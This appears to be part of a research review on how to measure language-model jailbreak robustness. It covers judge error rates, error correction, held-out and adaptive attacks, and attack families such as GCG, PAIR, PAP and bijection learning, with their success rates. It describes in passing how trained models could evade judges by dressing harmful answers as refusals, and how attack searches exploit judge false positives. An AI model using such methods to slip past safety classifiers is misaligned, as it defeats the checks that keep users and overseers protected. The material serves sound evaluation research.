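### How well automated judges agree with people

Mu compared six judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. One judge was the HarmBench classifier. The other five need a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave them all the same one so that differences between them would come from their methods.

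The first dataset, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses, including refusals, from four older models. JADES matched 92.3% of the human labels, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 score, 81.2%, compared with 92.5% for JADES. F1 penalizes both missed successes and false alarms.

The second dataset, JailMeter-Eva, is harder because it leaves out refusals. It has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, of which people labelled 73 as successes. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly flags. Readers can calculate both from Mu's published scores.

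| Judge, on JailMeter-Eva | Agreement with people | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 92% | 3.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 89% | 5.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 75% | 11.7% |

Agreement with people is a poor guide on its own, because a judge that called every response a failure would agree with them 78% of the time on this dataset, where 257 of the 330 responses are failures. The ranking also deserves some caution, because the team that developed JADES also built JailbreakQR, and the team that developed JailMeter, another of the six judges, also built JailMeter-Eva. However, JADES came first on both.

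*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results, with four judges, including HarmBench's, performing close to chance on responses from models under attack. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the audit tested judges on doubtful cases. Its labellers read only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and its accuracy tests used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. A judge's accuracy over a whole test would be higher. The ASR still depends on how the doubtful cases are judged, since people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful.

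### What judge errors do to the score

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, the rate a perfect judge would find. A share $\alpha$ of the responses are real successes, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those. The remaining $1-\alpha$ are failures, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected ASR is the sum of the two:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

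Solving for $\alpha$ gives the correction:

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

If TPR is higher than FPR, the expected measured ASR cannot be lower than FPR, however robust the model is. This matters most when training has worked, because real successes are then rare. If the true ASR were 1%, the JADES error rates from the table would give a measured ASR of about 4.8%, and four out of five recorded successes would be false.

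If the judge has the same error rates on both models' responses, the measured difference between their ASRs is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. As long as TPR is higher than FPR, the judge's errors make an improvement look smaller than it is but don't make one appear where there is none. If the error rates differ between the models, the measured ASR can fall even when robustness hasn't improved.

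### Why adversarial training makes this worse

In this invented example, the attack truly succeeds 10% of the time on both models. The judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05 on the starting model, and a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.01 on the trained model.

| Out of 1,000 responses | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 100 | 100 |
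| Real successes that the judge flags | 90 | 60 |
| Failures that the judge flags | 45 | 9 |
| Measured ASR | 13.5% | 6.9% |

The trained model seems about twice as robust, but only the judge's errors have changed. The judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 94.5% on the starting model's responses and 95.1% on the trained model's.

Adversarial training could easily cause a shift like this. R2D2, for example, trains the model towards a fixed refusal, which a judge will recognise almost every time, so FPR falls. The model may also learn to put apologies and warnings around the harmful answers it still gives. If the judge mistakes those answers for refusals, TPR falls too. By contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce meaningless text when it meets unsafe content, which may confuse judges further. The audit didn't include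 adversarially trained models, so it doesn't show how large these shifts are.

There is better evidence that judges' error rates differ between unrelated models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several messages, Meta's Llama Guard classifier agreed with people on 93% of responses from Llama 3.1-8B but only 79% of those from Qwen3-8B. After correction for chance agreement, the figures were 0.83 and 0.12. The judge built by Timm and colleagues was more consistent between models, missing 24.7% of real successes from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% from Grok 4.3. Its miss rate varied more by subject, from 11.4% in cyber to 33% in biology.

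Niloy and Rahaman show that even a small change in writing style can alter a result. They scored the same responses with a keyword judge and with a language model that labelled each response harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. Each model they tested received 250 prompts.

| Model | Keyword judge | Language model: harmful or partly harmful | Language model: harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
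| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the most vulnerable model according to the keyword judge and the least vulnerable if only clearly harmful responses count. Part of the reason is that the keyword list contained refusals with straight apostrophes, and some models write curly ones. At least 80 of the 472 successes the keyword judge recorded were refusals with curly apostrophes, and 49 of those came from Llama-3.1-8B, nearly half of that model's recorded successes. If adversarial training changed which apostrophe a model uses, the measured success rate could change even if the model's robustness did not.

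The language-model judge isn't a reliable reference either. Niloy and Rahaman hadn't validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than the judge did. The judge was a copy of Phi-4-14B, one of the models under test, and it read only the first 500 characters of each response. The table therefore shows that the ranking depends on the judge, but not which ranking is right.

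### Attacks that fool the judge

Many attacks try a large number of prompts and keep the ones that work, often using a judge's scores to pick them. The search then favours any response the judge flags, including harmless ones it flags by mistake.

Even without clever optimisation, a judge's false positives add up over repeated attempts, just as small chances of success do. If a judge has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, an attack with 100 attempts per request will have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 63% against a model that never gives harmful help. Real errors tend to cluster on particular requests, which lowers the figure, but measuring ASR over many attempts still requires a much more accurate judge than measuring it over one.

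*A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern with Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. The audit also found that, as the searches of several attacks progressed, people did not consistently judge the responses to be more harmful.

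An attack that searches directly for a high judge score is even more likely to exploit the judge's errors, so the judge that guides an attack shouldn't also decide whether it succeeded. This separation matters more for adaptive attackers like those that broke most of the twelve published defences, because they can search for a long time.

In the basic training loop, a judge may label which responses complied, and the model learns to avoid responses that the judge flags. The model could do this by refusing, or by writing harmful answers in a style that the judge misses. If the same judge scores the final test, both look like robustness.

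A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the audit, judges were sometimes wrong even when nearly all of them agreed. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that all the other judges had misclassified. A person therefore has to read a sample of the responses. For an ASR at k, the most useful ones to read are the flagged responses that each supposed success is based on.

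### Measuring and correcting the judge's errors

The tester should write down what counts as a success before seeing any results. Niloy and Rahaman chose their rule after they had the scores, so they could have picked the rule that gave the most striking result.

1. Draw a random sample of responses from each model under each attack, including responses that the judge marked as failures. Hide which model wrote them, shuffle them and label them by hand. A second person should label some of them independently.
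2. Estimate TPR and FPR separately for each combination of model and attack.
3. Correct each ASR with its own error rates.
4. Calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the ASR.

Timm and colleagues labelled 600 responses in much this way. Two people independently labelled a fifth of them, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.80. Whenever the judge and the human label disagreed, the team labelled the response again without seeing the earlier verdicts. The judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of real successes, so it was more likely to understate an attack's success than to overstate it.

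Labelling only the flagged responses takes less work, but it can't reveal missed successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the ASR this way, multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In the invented example, that share is 90 of 135 for the starting model and 60 of 69 for the trained one. The corrected rates would be 9% and 6%, so training would still appear to have removed a third of the successes.

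Using one set of error rates for both models is worse. Applying the starting model's rates to the trained model's 6.9% gives a corrected rate of 2.2%, so training would seem to have cut the true rate from 10% to 2.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real data, though the task was answering biology exam questions. One model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. One judge's raw verdicts put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Separate error rates brought the estimate to almost zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge could barely tell right from wrong answers for one of the models.

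The last step usually relies on a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on randomly redrawn data to measure how much the result varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of automated peer review, describes a version that is easy to adapt here. In each of 10,000 rounds, it redraws the test items, redraws the judge's two error rates from the range that the labelled sample supports, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

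Suppose the tester in the invented example has 1,000 judged responses per model and estimates the error rates from a separate set of 100 real successes and 200 real failures per model. If all the responses are independent, the approximate 95% intervals are as follows.

| | Starting model | Trained model | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ASR | 13.5% ± 2.1 | 6.9% ± 1.6 | 6.6 points ± 2.6 |
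| Corrected rate | 10% ± 4.1 | 10% ± 3.8 | 0 points ± 5.6 |

The raw scores show a statistically clear improvement that doesn't exist. The corrected scores are right, but they are so much less precise that they could not reveal a real improvement of a few points.

More labels would narrow the intervals, but real successes are hard to collect from a robust model. If 10% of responses are real successes, finding 100 of them requires labeling about 1,000 randomly chosen responses. If the whole test has only 1,000 responses, the tester might as well label them all by hand without the judge. The correction is useful in larger tests, such as 200 requests with 100 attempts each, which produce 20,000 responses, too many to label by hand.

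When the labelled responses are a random sample from the same test, Fiedler recommends a different estimate, PPI++. It starts with the success rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's ASR on the full test differs from its ASR on that sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is weaker, and if the judge is useless, the estimate uses the hand labels alone. In the biology test, the PPI++ estimate of the difference had the right direction but was too large, at 14.9 points.

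Correcting for a judge's errors works only if its error rates were measured on responses like those in the test. Maple and colleagues measured their judge on 859 labelled responses to attacks and found a false positive rate of 37.9% and a true positive rate of 83.6%. In the benchmark, the judge flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack, which is less than the measured false positive rate. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a true rate of −42%. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than those in the benchmark, so the error rates measured on them don't apply there. Some analysts replace a negative result with zero, which is reasonable when it falls just below zero by chance. When the result is this far below zero, the tester needs to label a new sample drawn from the test itself.

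## Testing with attacks that training did not use

Even with a perfect judge, a test can only show that the attacks in it failed. If a developer trains a model on 500 jailbreak prompts and then tests it on the same 500, the ASR will be low even if the model has only memorised them. The test needs held-out attacks, which are attacks the developer did not use to train the model or to choose its final version. The more these differ from the training attacks, the stronger the evidence from a low ASR that the model is robust.

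### What can be held out

A tester can hold out the requests, the attack prompts, a whole family of attacks or the threat model. The table gives an example of each for a model trained on GCG suffixes.

| New in the test | Example | What a low success rate would support |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | GCG suffixes attached to crimes that training never mentioned | The model hasn't just memorised which requests to refuse |
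| Attack prompts | Longer suffixes, or an optimised string placed before the request | The model resists this kind of attack, beyond the strings it trained on |
| Attack family | PAIR, or human-written jailbreaks | Resistance carries over to attacks that work in another way |
| Threat model | An attacker who can write the first words of the model's reply | Resistance holds against an attacker with powers that training didn't assume |

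The tests generally get harder from top to bottom. A new threat model only matters if the developer's claim covers it. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, assumes that attackers can't fine-tune the model or write the start of its reply. This assumption is reasonable for many chat services, but anyone who downloads an open model can do both.

It is less obvious what counts as a new family. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by their main mechanism:

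- searches guided by the model's probabilities or gradients, such as GCG
- small scrambles of the text
- prompts that another language model writes and refines, such as PAIR and TAP
- conversations that build up over several messages
- known weak spots, such as ciphers and less common languages
- human-designed persuasion and framing, such as PAP
- mutations of complete, ready-made prompts

*MIXAT* instead groups PAP, PAIR and TAP with AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts over many generations, because all four rephrase the request. It puts GCG in a separate group because GCG searches for individual tokens.

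Neither scheme reliably predicts which attacks a model will resist after training. The survey puts PAP and a well-known set of human-written jailbreaks in the same type, and TAP in another. Yet when *MIXAT* trained Zephyr-7B on PAP prompts alone, TAP's success rate fell from 85% to 5%, while that of the human-written jailbreaks fell only from 100% to 57.5%. A write-up should therefore name the attacks used in training and testing and explain how they differ, rather than just call the test attacks "unseen".

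In *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a defence that learns to strengthen or weaken some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, without changing the model's weights. They trained it on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts, then tested it on six other attacks. Five of these use gradients to search for strings of tokens, much as GCG does, and only PAIR works in a clearly different way. With 30 training examples, the defended version of OpenChat-3.5, an open chat model, failed to reject about 5% of the prompts from the five GCG-like attacks and 18% of those from PAIR. The average over all six attacks is 7%, which mostly reflects resistance to attacks like the ones in training.

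### How test material leaks into training

Leakage often comes from the requests, because many teams draw on the same few public collections. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's 200 standard requests on earlier sets, including AdvBench. A model trained on AdvBench may therefore have practised refusing some of HarmBench's test requests in slightly different words. HarmBench's ban on tuning also covers requests that mean the same as a test request. Obidov and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from four public collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. None of their test prompts appeared in training, but some could still have asked for the same thing as a training prompt.

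Suppose 50 of 200 test requests have near-duplicates in the training data, and an attack succeeds on 2% of those and 20% of the rest. The overall attack success rate is 15.5%, which understates the 20% that an attacker with new requests would achieve. To prevent this, the tester can group requests by what the attacker wants, then assign each whole group to either the training set or the test set. Software can find likely duplicates by comparing meanings, but someone should read the closest matches.

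Attack prompts can also leak into training. MixAT, the method that *MIXAT* introduces, trains on all 40 of PAP's persuasion strategies, so the paper's PAP test uses new requests but reuses the strategies. Human-written jailbreaks have circulated online for years and may be in any recent model's pretraining data. A leak into pretraining affects the model both before and after adversarial training, so it distorts the comparison between the two less than a leak into adversarial training does.

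Leakage can also happen after training, when a developer trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score. Suppose that ten versions are equally good, each with a true attack success rate of 12.5%, and the developer tests each one on 40 requests. If chance affects each version's score independently, the lowest score will average about 5%. Testing every version on the same requests would reduce this gap somewhat, because they would all face the same easy and hard cases, but the lowest score would still understate the true rate on average.

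The MixAT experiments show how hard this is to avoid. The team trained ten versions with different shares of paraphrased requests and tested them on the same 40 HarmBench requests used for the main results. Depending on the version, at least one attack succeeded on 5% to 22.5% of the requests, with no clear trend. The team chose a version that scored 15%, so they didn't simply pick the one with the lowest rate. Still, they made most of their design choices on Zephyr-7B and used these 40 requests throughout, so the requests weren't fully held out.

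They later ran the attacks that need less computation on 240 requests. At least one attack succeeded on 16 of them (6.7%), up from 0% on the original 40. A random 40 of the 240 would miss all 16 about one time in 20. The difference might come from tuning or luck, but the larger test is more reliable either way.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing between versions on a separate validation set and running the final test once. HarmBench provides 100 requests for this, and Obidov and colleagues tuned their defence on 60 prompts that they kept out of the final test. The attacks used for validation must also differ from those in the final test. If a developer keeps the version that best resists PAIR on the validation set, PAIR is no longer a held-out attack, even on new requests.

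### R2D2 and the limits of one training attack

R2D2, which was trained only on GCG suffixes, was an early example from 2024 of how uneven the protection can be. GCG succeeded against it 5.9% of the time (slightly above the 5.5% quoted earlier from the detailed results), compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most resistant model to GCG. R2D2 was also the most resistant model in the HarmBench tests to two variants of GCG, one that reuses suffixes and one that optimises a single suffix for many requests.

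R2D2's gains were less consistent against other families of attack. PAIR and TAP lost little of their success, and R2D2 also made less difference to Stochastic Few-Shot, another attack unlike GCG. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack for robustness to generalise. Later attacks on R2D2, covered in the next section, exposed further weaknesses.

Changing only the requests can also overturn a result. *MIXAT* tested R2D2 on 40 HarmBench requests and on 40 harmful requests from XSTest, a separate collection.

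| Attack | Zephyr-7B, HarmBench | R2D2, HarmBench | Zephyr-7B, XSTest | R2D2, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 90% | 87.5% |
| TAP | 85% | 15% | 80% | 62.5% |
| PAP | 87.5% | 65% | 60% | 55% |

R2D2 seems almost immune to PAIR on the HarmBench requests, where the attack succeeded on 3 of 40, but it is barely better than the undefended model on the XSTest requests, where PAIR succeeded on 35 of 40. PAIR's results vary from run to run. Three runs with the same requests against the CAT version of Zephyr (trained on shifted embeddings) succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. But the difference between R2D2's two results is about twice as large as that spread. The new requests removed nearly all of R2D2's apparent protection against PAIR, even though new requests are supposed to be the mildest form of held-out test.

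### Training on two kinds of attack

MixAT tries to cover more of the space of possible attacks. It starts with a PAP paraphrase of the harmful request, then shifts the paraphrase's embeddings as CAT does. The set of altered inputs is

$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of the request $x$, and $\delta$ is a shift no longer than $\epsilon$. By default, about half of the training batches start from paraphrases and the other half from plain requests. The paraphrases bring in changes of wording that small shifts can't reach, and the shifts cover a region around each paraphrase.

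*MIXAT* compares this method with several others on Zephyr-7B, using the same 40 HarmBench requests, so each request is worth 2.5 percentage points. The average column is calculated from the seven columns before it.

| Training | Plain request | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human-written | Average | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 85% | 97.5% | 90% | 85% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
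| R2D2 (GCG) | 7.5% | 65% | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% | 45% | 21% | 77.5% |
| CAT (shifted embeddings) | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| PAP only | 17.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 15% | 2.5% | 55% | 57.5% | 22% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 15% |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2% | 7.5% |

GCG never succeeds against R2D2, which was trained on GCG, but PAP succeeds on 65% of requests. Against the model trained only on PAP, PAP succeeds on 2.5% of requests and GCG on 55%. If each developer tested only with the attack they had trained on, both would report an almost perfect defence.

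MixAT does much better than R2D2 and the PAP-only model, with 6 vulnerable requests compared with 31, a difference too large to be due to chance. Its weakest result is against GCG, the test attack least like the paraphrases in its training. MixAT also refuses more harmless requests than the original Zephyr, a drawback discussed later.

To address this weakness, the team added GCG prompts to 10% of the training mix. GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 2.5%, while training time on one H200 GPU rose from about two hours to 16. The model probably did become more resistant, but GCG was no longer a held-out attack. The GCG results for this version therefore measure resistance to new requests and a longer search (500 steps, against 100 in training), not to a new family of attacks.

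Training against one family of attacks can make another family more effective. On Qwen2.5-32B, a larger open model, PAP-only training reduced PAP's success rate from 60% to 35% but raised AutoDAN's from 17.5% to 55%, or from 7 of 40 requests to 22. After this training, every request succeeded with at least one attack. A tester who hadn't also run AutoDAN on the model before the training would have missed the rise. On the same model, MixAT made none of the attacks more effective, and only 7.5% of requests succeeded with any attack.

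### Success on at least one attack

The last column of the main table gives the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. *MIXAT* calls it ALO-ASR, for "at least one". If $A$ is the set of attacks and $r_{i,a}$ is the model's response to request $q_i$ under attack $a$, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a\in A}J(r_{i,a},q_i)$$

For each request, the maximum is 1 if the judge counts any of the attacks as a success, and 0 otherwise. It shows whether an attacker who tries every attack in the list would succeed. The average across attacks instead gives the success rate of an attacker who tries one attack chosen at random, and few real attackers would stop after one failure.

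The difference is large for R2D2, which has an average of 21%, but at least one attack succeeds on 77.5% of requests. PAP alone succeeds on 26 of the 40 requests, and the other attacks add five more. The average also depends on which attacks the tester includes. Adding five attacks that worked like GCG and never succeeded would lower R2D2's average to 12%, although the model would be no safer. The share of requests with at least one success would remain 77.5%.

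This share can't be worked out from the separate success rates, because it depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same requests. The rates only set limits:

$$\max_{a}\mathrm{ASR}_a\;\le\;\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\ \sum_a\mathrm{ASR}_a\Big)$$

For R2D2, the limits are 65% and 100%. For MixAT, they are 12.5% and 17.5%. The actual figure for MixAT is 15%, so one request succeeded with both GCG and the human-written jailbreaks. A tester should publish the verdict for each request under each attack, so that others can calculate the combined rate for any set of attacks.

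Adding an attack can raise the combined rate but never lower it, so the rate depends as much on the test as on the model. MixAT's rate is 0% if the test includes only plain requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN. Adding GCG raises it to 12.5%, and also adding human-written jailbreaks raises it to 15%. An eighth attack might raise it again. The combined rate is therefore the minimum that an attacker with these and other methods could achieve on the same requests. Rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same attacks with the same budgets.

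The judge's false positives add up across attacks as they do across attempts, so a person should read the responses counted as successes in the combined rate. The write-up should also report each attack's success rate to show which attacks still work.

### Different settings of one attack

An attack may have dozens of configurations. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested how much information is lost when a paper reports only its best configuration. They ran nine configurations of PAIR, combining three instruction templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. They also ran 36 configurations of bijection learning, which teaches the model a made-up alphabet through examples and then sends the request in that alphabet. The test used 100 HarmBench requests and the HarmBench classifier.

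| Attack and model | Average configuration | Best configuration | At least one configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The best configuration's success rate was between 18 and 33 percentage points lower than the share of requests that succeeded under at least one configuration, which the study calls Union Coverage. Union Coverage is calculated in the same way as success on at least one attack, but across the settings of a single attack.

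This matters for adversarial training because a developer might train against the best-known configuration and test with it too. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best bijection configuration succeeded on 17 requests. If training blocked that configuration completely and changed nothing else, a test with it would show a success rate of zero, but other configurations would still succeed on at least 26 requests.

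Maple and colleagues propose a second measure, the Variant Sensitivity Measure, which shows how far the best configuration is from typical:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

On Mistral-7B, it is 0.43 for PAIR and 0.80 for bijection learning. A high value means that the headline rate depends on finding the right settings. But the tester can also raise the value by including settings that never work. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 bijection configurations never succeeded. Union Coverage doesn't have this weakness, since such settings add nothing to it.

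The best bijection configuration for each model left all 26 letters unchanged, so the requests weren't in code. Some of those successes may come from models that would have answered a plain request, and only a baseline of plain requests could show this. PAIR's gaps of 18 and 19 points don't depend on the made-up alphabet, but they may come partly from extra attempts, since three templates give the attacker three tries. Running the best template three times would show how much the variety adds. None of the models was adversarially trained, so the gaps may differ for models that were.

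Testing every setting is impractical for an attack as slow as GCG. The tester can still list the settings they tried, test the starting model and the trained model on the same ones, and keep some settings out of training.

### Separating the attacks from the extra safety data

Adversarial training gives a model both attack prompts and many examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and the refusals alone might account for much of the improvement. This is especially a concern with Zephyr-7B, which has so few safeguards that almost any refusal training would have helped. It complied with 85% of plain harmful requests, while R2D2 complied with 7.5%.

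To find out what the attacks contributed, the developer needs a control model. This is the starting model trained on the same harmful requests, refusals and ordinary data, for the same number of updates, but with no attacks applied to the requests. The total improvement then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{start}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{trained}}=(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{start}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{control}})+(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{control}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{trained}})$$

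Suppose a held-out attack succeeds on 60% of requests against the starting model, 25% against the control and 20% against the adversarially trained model. Training reduced the ASR by 40 percentage points, of which 35 came from the safety data and only five from the attacks. This split matters to a developer deciding whether to use adversarial training, which can take many times more computation. It may not matter to a developer deciding whether to release the model, because the model is equally robust either way.

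Obidov and colleagues ran a version of this control. They trained their defence on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. One training set divided the harmful prompts equally between plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts. Other training sets each used only one of these types. The table shows averages over five models and nine kinds of test prompt.

| Harmful training prompts | Harmful test prompts rejected |
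|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 71.2% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% |
| Mixture of all three | 96.6% |
| GCG only | 97.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% |

Training on plain requests alone worked nearly as well as training on the mixture, and the two versions refused similar shares of harmless requests. The 0.14-point gap between the two versions is no larger than the variation when the team repeated the mixed training with other random seeds. Training on attacks may still have helped somewhat, because a model trained only on human-written jailbreaks failed to reject 1.7% of harmful prompts, about half as many as the model trained on plain requests.

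These results may not apply to full adversarial training. The defence adjusts a small part of a frozen model and was trained on only 30 examples, and the test counts refusals rather than harmful answers. The test prompts also weren't optimised against the defended models. When GCG and PAIR targeted a defended model, the version trained on plain requests rejected 85.2% of prompts on average. There is no matching figure for the mixture, so training on attacks might matter more against an adaptive attacker. Mazeika and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which training on a fixed set of harmful prompts gave poor results.

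A control can also isolate one feature of a training method. *MIXAT* compares its method, MixAT, with DualAT, which uses the same paraphrases and embedding shifts but never applies both to the same request. When half of the batches used paraphrases, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests against MixAT and 22.5% against DualAT, a difference of only three requests. But across nine paraphrase shares from 10% to 90%, MixAT had the lower rate in eight, and the average rates were 14% for MixAT and 38% for DualAT. This is good evidence that combining paraphrases and embedding shifts in a single attack helps.

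## Letting the attacker adapt to the trained model

Testers usually choose an attack method before seeing the trained model, even when the attack played no part in training. Real attackers watch how a model responds and adapt. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that an adaptive attack should come after the developers have finished the defence, and that the attacker may use everything known about it, limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack, much as they would need new test data.

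### Why saved prompts mislead

The easiest test is to collect prompts that broke the starting model and replay them on the trained one. Their success rate will almost always fall, whether or not the model has become more robust, because the tester chose prompts that already worked on the starting model.

Suppose that a candidate prompt has probability $p$ of succeeding on the starting model and $p'$ on the trained model. The tester tries each candidate once on the starting model and keeps the ones that work. A candidate's chance of entering the collection is therefore $p$, and the collection's expected success rate on the trained model is

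$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p\,p'\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p\,]}$$

Suppose 5% of candidate prompts succeed 80% of the time on the starting model and the rest never do. If the tester saves the prompts that work and replays them on that same model, they succeed 80% of the time. If training then leaves the model just as vulnerable but changes which prompts work, so that a new random 5% of candidates succeed 80% of the time, the saved prompts will succeed only 4% of the time. An attacker who started a new search would find working prompts as easily as before, even though the success rate of the saved prompts fell by 95%.

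Real training won't change a model's weaknesses so completely, but saved attacks do quickly become less effective. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as tricking a model that assesses peer reviews into accepting a paper. They saved the sequence of inputs from each of 62 successful attacks and replayed it three times on each of three models. Replays succeeded 67% of the time on the model that the attack had originally beaten, and 12% of the time on the other two.

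The collection's success rate started at 100% and fell by a third when the prompts were replayed on a model that nobody had trained further. Part of that drop may come from a stricter rule for counting successes in the replays. A trained model resembles its starting model more than it resembles another company's product, so saved prompts should usually keep more than 12% of their success. Even so, the tester should at least replay them on both models instead of comparing the trained model's score with the original 100%.

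A fixed attack can give misleading results even if nobody chose it by testing it on the starting model. Nasr and colleagues tested the same models in 80 scenarios, using both a standard planted instruction from AgentDojo and their own adaptive search. Meta SecAlign is a trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the first two rows show a model before and after training. Spotlighting, in the last row, marks off the trusted text in the prompt and tells the model to pay more attention to it.

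| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |

Training removed six sevenths of the risk as measured by the fixed attack, but it protected about three of the 80 scenarios from the adaptive search. The search did need more queries to break the trained model, which has some value to a defender. The 2% quoted earlier for Meta SecAlign is its reported score on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, not a result from these 80 scenarios.

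For GPT-5 Mini, however, the fixed attack underestimated the benefit of Spotlighting because it never succeeded, with or without the defence. The adaptive search found that Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate by 28 percentage points.

### When the search fails but the weakness remains

Starting a new search on the trained model avoids the problem with saved prompts, but training may have made the model harder to search without making it safer. A gradient-based attack changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss. In what researchers call gradient masking, those directions stop being a useful guide, and the search stalls even though inputs that break the model still exist.

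Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the team could not reduce their robustness below what their developers had claimed.

However, one of the seven broken defences combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. The encoded input changes in jumps, so ordinary gradients give an attacker little guidance. The developers designed an attack for encoded images and trained the network against it. The network then classified 80% of images correctly under that attack.

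The developers could have seen a problem in their own results. Accuracy fell to 67% when they used altered images optimised against a different network, and an attack designed for their own network should have lowered it further. Athalye and colleagues then adapted their attack to the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The developers had trained the network against a weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

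Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a failing search. The table adds the borrowed inputs from the thermometer case.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| Attacks without the weights beat attacks that use them | An attacker with the weights can do everything the other attacker can |
| Borrowed inputs beat freshly optimised ones | A search on the model itself should find something at least as good |
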